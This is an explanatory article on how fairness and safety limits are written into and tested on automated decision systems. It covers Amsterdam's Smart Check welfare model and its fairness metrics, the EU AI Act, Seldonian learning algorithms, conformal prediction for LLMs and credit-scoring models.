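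France Travail, the state employment agency, is testing a similar tool to choose which jobseekers to check. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026) describes it as a decision tree, a model that sorts files through a sequence of simple tests, which the agency fitted to 60,000 past checks. An agency can usually show someone the path their file took through a small tree, which is about as good an explanation as a fitted model allows. La Quadrature du Net has the list of 26 variables but not the tests, so it cannot simulate whom the tool selects.

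### Germany and the EU AI Act

German law limits full automation according to the type of decision. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to waive a debt. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether someone meets a condition, such as being suitable for a post. Section 35a does not mention learning, so its wording does not exclude a fitted model. But an authority has little reason to use a model to predict the outcome, rather than calculate it, when the law allows only one right answer.

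Germany has a separate code for social benefits with a looser test. It allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Both laws require the authority to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic process would miss. Mia, who earned nothing while she claimed benefits, could have used such a rule to have her real earnings considered.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system by its technology, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Because adapting is optional, a model that stays fixed after deployment can qualify. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically.

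The Act puts its heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as decisions on benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

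Robodebt was used to reclaim benefits, but the exclusion would almost certainly cover a European version of it. Even if the system inferred fortnightly earnings from a yearly total, people had written the rule it used, which was to divide by 26. The high-risk duties would therefore not apply, however many people received a wrong demand. If the authority used a fitted model to choose whose records to compare, that part might well count as AI, but the faulty arithmetic would still fall outside the Act.

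The French conditions would have come closer to addressing the fault, because they also apply to written formulas. Mia's letter would have had to disclose the algorithm, and although she would still have had to appeal, the official who heard her appeal could not have upheld the debt on the averaged figure alone.

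## Amsterdam's welfare screening model and its fairness target

From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a statistical model for choosing which new welfare applications to investigate. The city built it around a population constraint, which the French ruling does not require. The target was for the model to wrongly flag the same share of every demographic group. The model missed this target in its first test, came close after the city adjusted the training data, and missed again on live applications in 2023. The city then dropped it.

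### How Smart Check scored an application

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official cited in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to do the caseworker's initial review, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find problems more often. No one could lose a benefit because of a flag from the model alone. One employee would check the flag, another would investigate and a third would decide, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check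 entry in the Algorithm Register, a government list of public algorithms.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of statistical model that gives each feature (a fact about the applicant) its own curve. The curve for the number of addresses on file, for instance, shows how much each possible number adds to the total or takes off it. To score an application, the program reads one value off each curve and adds them up:

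total = constant + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + … + f₁₅(feature 15)

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

The lender's formula for Anna and Ben has the same form, except that its two curves are straight lines. Here the fitting procedure builds the curves gradually. It takes one feature, finds a few cut-points that slightly reduce the remaining error, and adds that small correction to the feature's curve. It then moves on to the next feature, cycling through them many times. Some models of this type also include terms for pairs of features.

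Smart Check used 15 features, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses, and the city sent any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. Suppose, with invented values, that one applicant's total is 0.1 before the program counts her addresses, and that having three addresses adds 0.2. The model converts her total of 0.3 into a score of 0.574 and flags her. With a single address that added nothing, she would have scored 0.525 and passed, and an official could see that the number of addresses made the difference.

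The city left gender, nationality, age and postcode out of the model. The remaining features could still be correlated with nationality, and removing a sensitive attribute does not always remove the discrimination. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call this the redlining effect.

The labels were a bigger problem. The city fitted the model to 3,400 past investigations, which its own staff had labelled according to whether they thought each case had been worth investigating. "Wrongly flagged" therefore means that city staff disagreed with the flag. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city admitted these judgements were open to interpretation. If staff had been harsher on non-Dutch applicants, the model would have learned to be harsher too, and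 a test against similar labels would not have revealed it.

### An equal share of wrongly flagged people

There are several ways to compare how often a model wrongly flags two groups. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
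| False positive rate (FPR): wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (FDR): wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged as measured by false positive share, and 70% more likely as measured by false positive rate (FPR). By false discovery rate (FDR), Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage, because flags on them were wrong more often.

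The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups because an unfounded investigation harms the person investigated, and officials wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured the efficiency of the predictions and did not adequately reflect the overall effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share was also easier to calculate. The city only had to investigate the people it flagged and count the applicants in each group, whereas the false positive rate requires an estimate of how many unflagged people also had nothing wrong with their applications.

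However, equal shares would not give blameless people in the two groups equal chances of being flagged. If the non-Dutch share in the table fell to 13.70%, to match the Dutch one, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have a 34% chance of a flag, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. The non-Dutch group in these data contained fewer blameless people, so the same number of wrong flags would be spread over fewer people. Anyone who defines fairness as equal treatment of the blameless would find a specification gap here. It is also unclear how a court would judge any of these measures. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists often can't tell how far statistical methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

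The city ran the first model in May 2022 on applications from the previous year, and staff re-investigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people, they found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which public bodies rarely do, and found that their errors were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The model was more biased overall.

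### Why the measures conflict

A short derivation links the FPR to the FDR. In a group of N people, a fraction p (the base rate) is worth investigating. The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of the people worth investigating that the model flags.

1. The number of correct flags is p × N × TPR.
2. For every correct flag there are FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is p × N × TPR × FDR ÷ (1 − FDR).
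3. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who are not worth investigating gives the FPR:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × TPR

The base rate for each group can be calculated from the published figures for the first model. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the blameless ones, so blameless applicants made up 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40.3% of the group. The base rate was therefore about 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants, and the same calculation gives 47.0% for Dutch applicants. The true positive rates work out to 59.2% and 44.4%, respectively.

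Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439

Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259

Both results match the table. The base rates are far too high to apply to all applicants, since caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. The rates come from a selected set of cases labelled by city staff and do not show who in Amsterdam makes mistakes on welfare forms.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an equivalent formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reporters had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be classed as high-risk. The tool's developer answered that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If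 the FDR and the TPR were the same for both groups, the first factor in the formula would make the FPR 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

What Chouldechova proved is that when base rates differ, a tool with equal FDRs can't also have equal FPRs and equal TPRs. It could still equalise one of the two. (The exceptions are degenerate, such as a tool that never makes a wrong flag.)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

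- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% really have the property that the score predicts, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the property have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the property have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so it also applies to Amsterdam's caseworkers.

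*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a result that when base rates differ, no two of equal flagging rates, equal error rates and calibration can hold together. All these results take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets people change their behaviour in response to the rule, and constructs cases in which equal error rates and equal false discovery rates hold together.

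### Reweighting the past cases

The city tried to remove the nationality bias by reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others when the model is fitted. Kamiran and Calders set out the standard formula. In an invented example, a city has 1,000 past cases, 600 from Western and 400 from non-Western applicants, and staff labelled 510 of the 1,000 worth investigating.

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if label and group were unrelated | Weight |
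| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

The third column applies the overall rate of 51% to each group, and the weight is the third column divided by the second. When the city refits the model, an error on a blameless non-Western applicant counts 1.23 times as much as it normally would. Both groups have a base rate of 51% in the weighted data, so features that stand in for nationality do less to improve the fit. Amsterdam's own four weights moved in the same directions as these.

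On the test data, this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. The city did not correct the other biases, and men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference grew. The city had not tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could appear to treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

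The FDR gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. The theorems show that certain gaps can't all be zero together. They don't establish Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

A crude change to the first model gives a counterexample. If the city had discarded 41% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, the two FPRs would have been equal. The non-Dutch FDR would have stayed at 33.33%, because random deletion removes correct and wrong flags at the same rate, and the other two gaps in the table of measures would have narrowed. Nobody would recommend this change, because it requires the applicant's nationality and would miss about 145 more problem cases per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Among people left without a flag, the share worth investigating would also rise from 52% to 57% for non-Dutch applicants and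 stay at 40% for Dutch ones, widening a gap that the table leaves out.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how much truth there is in the whack-a-mole picture. Their result holds for scores that are calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. They take the gaps in calibration and in average scores between two groups, weight them by how many people they affect, and show that

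weighted sum of the gaps = mean squared error × (the group's share of positive cases − its share of negative cases)

If accuracy stays the same, so does the right-hand side, and an adjustment can only move unfairness from one measure to another. The total shrinks when the model becomes more accurate, which allows every gap to narrow at once, and grows when the model becomes less accurate. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so a small total does not guarantee small gaps. In tests on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness adjustments mostly exchanged one kind of gap for another, which is roughly what happened in Amsterdam.

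*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that, despite the theorems, many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible fairness criteria if the people setting the limits tolerate small differences between groups.

### The 2023 pilot

After reweighting, the city piloted Smart Check on real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to between June and August 2023, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July and also gives an end date in September. Officials had planned to start in March. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model or stopped screening altogether.

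The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Both biases had reversed since the first test. Investigations increased, although the city had built the model to reduce them, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before.

Distribution shift probably explains most of the extra investigations. Caseworkers had chosen the training cases because something looked suspicious, and more than half proved worth investigating. In the pilot, the model scored everyone who applied. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of the new applications were, and nothing else differed. The odds for every score would then shrink by the same factor. An applicant investigated for scoring 0.56 would have odds of (0.56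 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) = 0.096, or about a 9% chance of being worth investigating.

Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have dealt with this by raising the cut-off. The reversed nationality bias is harder to explain. The weights may have overcorrected. The city had calculated them from past investigations, and the groups may have differed less among new applicants than among the people caseworkers had already picked out.

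Chance may also have contributed. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often. Even if the underlying rates were identical, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 11% of the time. Some learning algorithms are designed to account for chance by bounding a group measure with a stated confidence, but reweighting provides no such bound.

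Reweighting was a soft constraint. It changed how heavily errors on past cases counted during fitting, but nothing in the finished program checked the false positive share or blocked flags that would move it off target. Even during fitting, the weights were only loosely tied to the city's target, because Kamiran and Calders designed them to equalise how often a model selects people from each group, while Amsterdam wanted to equalise how often it selected them wrongly. A fairness term in the fitting objective, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) adds to an explainable boosting machine, would also have been a soft constraint. The only firm check was the officials' count of wrong flags during the pilot, which came after investigators had already dealt with the applicants.

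### The decision to stop and the outside audit

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the project was finally shelved in autumn 2024, so it may have continued for some time after the pilot.

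Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, with valuable input into the design. The council's comments did lead the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. But in March 2022, long before the city stopped, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It also called the method disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

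Most of the published figures come from an audit in which Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests and city staff ran them on the real data, because privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records. The journalists received totals for eight demographic characteristics. They had to trust that the totals were genuine, though they saw no sign of tampering. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same. Each total covered only one characteristic, so the audit could not test de Zwart's worry about migrant women.

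The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, thought this avoided the real question, since many of the objections to the model applied equally to the caseworkers. The city promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

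## The 2019 experiments with learning algorithms that must pass a safety test

Amsterdam adjusted its welfare screening model to meet a fairness target, but a live pilot showed that the model had missed it. In November 2019, well before that pilot, *Science* published *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, in which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues described a way to test a model against such a target before anyone uses it. Their learning algorithms hold back part of their data for a final test and return no model if the test fails. They called these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

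### Choosing a model and testing it

The user supplies a function g that measures unwanted behaviour, scaled so that a model θ is acceptable when g(θ) is zero or less. For a model that classifies tumours, g could be the share of malignant tumours it labels benign, minus 4%. The user also picks δ, the highest acceptable chance of ending up with an unacceptable model. An algorithm a, which turns a dataset D into a model a(D), is Seldonian if

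Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Only the data are random here, since a given model either misses more than 4% of malignant tumours or doesn't. If δ is 5%, and many hospitals each drew their own dataset from the same source and ran the algorithm, at most about 5% of them would receive a model that misses more than 4%.

The first algorithm in the paper works in four steps:

1. It sets aside 20% of the data for choosing a model and 80% for testing it.
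2. Using only the 20%, it looks for the most accurate model that it expects to pass the test.
3. On the other 80%, it calculates an upper bound on g that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

In the second step, the algorithm deliberately overestimates the margin that the test will add, because a candidate that only just met the limit would usually fail. The test needs separate data because a model can fit the quirks of the data used to choose it and so look safer on those data than it is. The guarantee also weakens if someone keeps trying new candidates on the same test data. If 20 bad candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%.

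The upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages:

bound = average in the test data + b × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2m)

Here m is the number of test cases and b is the width of the quantity's range, which is 1 if the quantity lies between 0 and 1. For such a quantity, the margin at 95% confidence is √(ln 20 ÷ 2,000) = 0.039 with 1,000 cases and 0.012 with 10,000.

Suppose a hospital tests a candidate model on 1,000 malignant tumours and the model misses 20, or 2%. The bound is 5.9%, above the 4% limit, so the hospital gets no model. With 10,000 tumours and the same 2% miss rate, the bound would be 3.2% and the candidate would pass. The refusal in the smaller test is overcautious because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the data. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives a bound of about 2.9%.

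In a test on synthetic job applicants, the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 records before it returned a model more often than not. Thomas and colleagues therefore also built versions that use Student's t-test, which accounts for the observed spread of the data. These needed only about 10,000 records. They are called "quasi-Seldonian" because the t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true. The approximation can fail badly for rare events. If the candidate missed none of the 1,000 tumours, the spread would be zero and the t-test would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 0%, while the exact calculation would put it at 0.3%.

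### The cost of certainty

Greater confidence requires a fairly small increase in the margin. With 10,000 cases, cutting δ from 5% to one in a million raises the Hoeffding margin from 0.012 to 0.026. But δ can never reach zero, because ln(1/δ) would be infinite and no candidate could pass. UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, explains that an algorithm that had to be certain could never act.

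A stricter limit on failures takes far more trials to verify. The lender needed 3,000 applications without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that its violation rate was below 0.1%. For a limit of one failure in a million, the same calculation gives about three million trials without a failure. If one trial failed, the test would need about 4.7 million. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would need 1.5 trillion even with no failures, because the inequality's margin is the same for rare events as for common ones.

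A hospital that sees 500 malignant tumours a year would need 6,000 years to collect three million cases. A simulator can run that many in much less time, but the result applies to the simulator. Researchers who wanted firm limits on an aircraft collision-avoidance network used proofs that cover all inputs and involve no failure probability.

### Predicting students' grades

The first experiment used records of 43,303 university students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exams. The average prediction error was how far the predictions for each sex were too high or too low on average. The limit allowed the two averages to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with δ set at 5%.

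| Method | Average error for women minus average error for men |
| --- | --- |
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a weak penalty for the gap | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a strong penalty for the gap | −0.04 |
| Safety test | 0.03 |
| Safety test and weak penalty | 0.03 |
| Safety test and strong penalty | 0.01 |

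The standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The penalties are soft constraints. The strong one brought the average gap inside the limit, but Thomas and colleagues judged from the spread of its results that the gap would still exceed 0.05 more than 5% of the time. A user would also have to find the right strength by trial and error, whereas the algorithms with a safety test stayed inside the limit at either strength. Their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

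The researchers refitted each model 43,303 times in this experiment, leaving out one student each time, and the new algorithms returned a solution in every run. But the runs shared almost all of their data, so they come close to being a single trial repeated.

A second test on the same students varied the amount of data much more widely. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0. The test used five definitions of fairness and 250 trials for each sample size. The new algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials throughout, but with little data they often returned no model. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, always returned a model, and each broke the limit under at least one definition.

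The limits in this second test were loose. One allowed the false positive rates for men and women to differ by 20 percentage points. Amsterdam's first model had an 18-point gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, so it would have met a limit of that size and, with a large enough sample, passed the test.

### Setting insulin doses in a simulator

People with type 1 diabetes often use a calculator to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal:

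dose = (blood sugar − target) ÷ CF + carbohydrates in the meal ÷ CR

CF and CR are settings that someone has to tune for each person. A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate adds 6 units of insulin to the dose at a CR of 10, and about 7 at a CR of 8.5. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. Too little leaves blood sugar high.

The researchers used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. They assumed that a doctor had set a range of CR and CF values for one simulated adult, and that the calculator drew new settings from this range every day. The algorithm could replace the range with one of 27 smaller ones, each a quarter of the size. The limit was that the new range must not produce a worse score for low blood sugar than the doctor's range, again with δ at 5%. The score counted severe episodes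 more heavily.

The algorithm evaluated each smaller range using the past days whose settings fell inside it, with a correction from a similar simulated patient to reduce noise. Because there were only 27 candidates, it tested them all on the same days instead of splitting the data. It divided δ by 28 to allow for the repeated testing, with one share for each candidate and one for the doctor's range.

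The researchers ran 200 trials for each amount of data. A standard learning algorithm, whose objective already penalised low blood sugar, always proposed a change. With little data, that change often made low blood sugar more common, and the chance of this fell to 5% only with about 75 days of data. The algorithm with the safety test made no harmful change in any trial. It sometimes returned a new range with a month of data, often did from about 75 days, and always did by about 180 days. When it returned none, the patient kept the doctor's range. No failures in 200 trials is good evidence for a failure rate below 1.5%, by the same calculation as for the three million.

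After a change, the patient's blood sugar was often too high for longer. This did not violate the limit, which covered only low blood sugar, so it is a clear case of a specification gap. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a limit on time spent with high blood sugar. Each of the 27 ranges would have broken that limit or worsened the overall result, and the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial.

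Both experiments used the t-test, so the 5% figure is approximate. Both also drew on the same students or simulated patient for fitting and final evaluation. The results therefore support the statistics but don't show how well the guarantee would hold in a hospital where patients change their diet or fall ill.

### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal prediction is a related method that is more widely used, partly because it works with a model that already exists. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else trained. Conformal prediction doesn't change the model. It gives each case a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

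The customer-service LLM gave its four possible actions probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Suppose the operator has 999 past requests for which staff recorded the right action, and wants lists of actions that include the right one 90% of the time. The operator notes the probability the model gave to the right action for each past request, sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest, and uses the 900th as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 15%, the list for a new request contains every action with a probability of at least 15%. In this example, those actions are looking up the order and escalating the case.

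The 90% comes from counting. If the new request is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, its right action is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of reaching the cut-off. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. The 90% holds however complicated or inaccurate the model is, though a poor model produces longer lists.

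The 90% is an average over all requests. If four-fifths of the requests are easy and their lists contain the right action 99% of the time, the average is still 90% when the lists for the remaining fifth contain it only 54% of the time.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from right-or-wrong lists to other kinds of loss. The operator picks a loss between 0 and 1 and a setting that makes the system more or less cautious, and then chooses the least cautious setting for which

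(sum of losses on n calibration cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) applies this to radiotherapy to limit how often software passes a treatment plan that should fail its quality check.

For LLMs, a common approach is to split an answer into separate claims, score each one, and delete those below a cut-off. The loss can be set to 1 if any false claim remains and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration answers and an α of 5%, the operator needs the lowest cut-off at which at most 49 answers still contain a false claim. The share of remaining claims that are false would not work as the loss, because deleting a true claim raises it. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) lists this restriction as a limitation of the method, which requires exchangeable cases and a loss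 that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) notes that the most cautious setting must also meet the limit in every case. Here that setting deletes every claim, so an operator with a weak LLM could satisfy the guarantee with blank answers.

Deleting claims also leaves gaps in the text. According to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), some methods use an LLM to smooth over the gaps, which can add new false claims after the check. The paper proposes shifting the model's probabilities towards reliable answers from the start, so that the text needs no repair.

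### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

An operator can break the exchangeability assumption even if its customers stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the models' parameters. They tested eight small LLMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and aimed for lists that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The lists contained it 90.2% of the time when they calibrated and used the models in the same configuration. When the configurations differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%.

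The customer-service example shows how temperature can do this. At a temperature of 1, escalating the case has a probability of 20.2%, so it makes the list. At 0.5, the probability falls to 8.7%, below the 15% cut-off, so a customer whose case needs escalating gets a list without that option.

The effect varied a lot between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the lists longer than necessary. One remedy is to calibrate separately for each configuration and use the most cautious cut-off. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this restores the guarantee for every configuration tested this way, but it makes the lists longer. An operator that rents an LLM from another company may not be told when the configuration changes, so it can't be sure it tested the right ones.

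Other researchers deal with changes in the cases themselves. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones, and reports better coverage than the standard method on questions from unfamiliar subjects. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) allows for a changing mix of known groups, provided that a classifier can identify each case's group well enough. In its test on detecting false statements by LLMs, the standard method also came close to the target on average, but its results varied more across mixes.

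*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a similar extension of Seldonian algorithms, by Giguere and colleagues, for users who know the future proportions of each demographic group or a range for them. Given a range, the safety test uses the worst bound within it.

All of these methods replace exchangeability with a narrower assumption about what can change. A lender could use them to prepare for more self-employed applicants, if it already had some in its data. They would not help much in the first recession after the lender opened, when people with the same files default more often than before.

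### Whether such a limit counts as enforced

One objection is that δ is easy to misread. It covers every run of the algorithm, including those that return nothing, because the requirement counts "no solution found" as acceptable. Suppose δ is 5% and 100 hospitals set a limit that none of their candidate models can meet. On average, up to five hospitals get a model that passed the test by mistake, and the rest get none. The guarantee holds, yet every model in use breaks the limit. A hospital that receives a model therefore can't conclude that the model has a 95% chance of being acceptable.

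Some methods for LLMs count errors differently. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) bounds the share of false answers among those the system accepts, which is closer to what someone who relies on the answers wants to know. It also tries to identify questions for which no acceptable rate is achievable.

Refusing is also harmless only if the alternative is acceptable. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which extends the approach to the later effects of decisions, defines a refusal as always fair. This was reasonable in the insulin experiment, because the patient kept an existing treatment and the limit only required not making it worse. In Amsterdam, a refusal would have sent applications back to caseworkers who had biases of their own.

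Whether some chance of failure is tolerable depends mostly on what is being limited. No one can guarantee that a population constraint will hold for future cases, because no one knows who will apply next year. For such a constraint, a test that blocks any model without enough evidence of compliance is about the strongest enforcement possible, and much stronger than Amsterdam's reweighting, as long as the operator keeps checking that new cases resemble the old ones.

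The argument is much weaker for a limit that software can check in each case. A lender that wants no loans above 40% of declared income has no reason to accept a 5% chance of a bad model when a one-line monitor can block every violation. When no program can recognise the harm in a single output, a statistical test can limit only the average harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian split and test to the training of LLMs. A model that passes has a bound on its measured harm across prompts like those in the test, but it can still give a dangerous reply to an individual user.

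## Credit scoring, where limits are built into the model

The algorithms in the 2019 experiments fitted a model and then tested whether it met a limit. Lenders often restrict the form of the model before they fit it, which makes some violations impossible. The most common restriction is that a worse record may never improve an applicant's score. This holds for every applicant, including those unlike anyone the lender has dealt with before. In tests on public credit data, the restriction usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

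### Written and fitted parts of a loan decision

A loan decision typically goes through four stages:

| Stage | Example | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility rules | Refuse if repayments exceed 40% of income | People write them |
| Score | Probability of default | People choose the inputs and the type of model, and a fitting procedure sets the parameters |
| Cut-off | Refuse above 15% | People write it, usually after looking at past losses |
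| Reasons for refusal | "Recent missed payment" | People write the list, and software picks from it using the score |

With all four stages in place, neither Anna nor Ben gets a loan. Anna's 21.7% probability of default is above the cut-off, and Ben's repayments break the 40% rule.

*A Modern Dilemma*, by an engineer at the US bank Capital One, recommends written rules where people know the exact logic, and machine learning where they need a prediction. It also shows how to feed a model's output into rules. In its fraud example, when the model accepts a transaction with less than 50% confidence, a written rule marks it as fraudulent if the name or address check fails.

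The division between software and staff also needs a rule. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, points out that automating a criterion turns it completely into a rule, even if officials used to apply it with some judgement. Someone then has to specify how staff should combine the software's output with everything it doesn't assess, which is difficult if they can't see how the software reached that output. Suppose Anna tells a loan officer that she missed her payment because she was in hospital. The officer can work out what her score would be without the missed payment if he can see that it added 0.8, but he has to guess if he sees only the figure of 21.7%.

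### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Lenders might accept a model that nobody can understand if it predicted defaults much better. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, ran a contest for explainable models of credit risk. Entrants received about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, each with 23 features, and had to predict which borrowers would be at least 90 days late with a payment within the first two years.

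*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that won a special recognition award. The team sorted the features into ten groups, such as those about the length of a person's credit history. In their "two-layer additive risk model", a small points formula turns each group into its own probability of default, and a final formula combines the ten probabilities. The model classified 73.8% of borrowers correctly and had an AUC of 0.806. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

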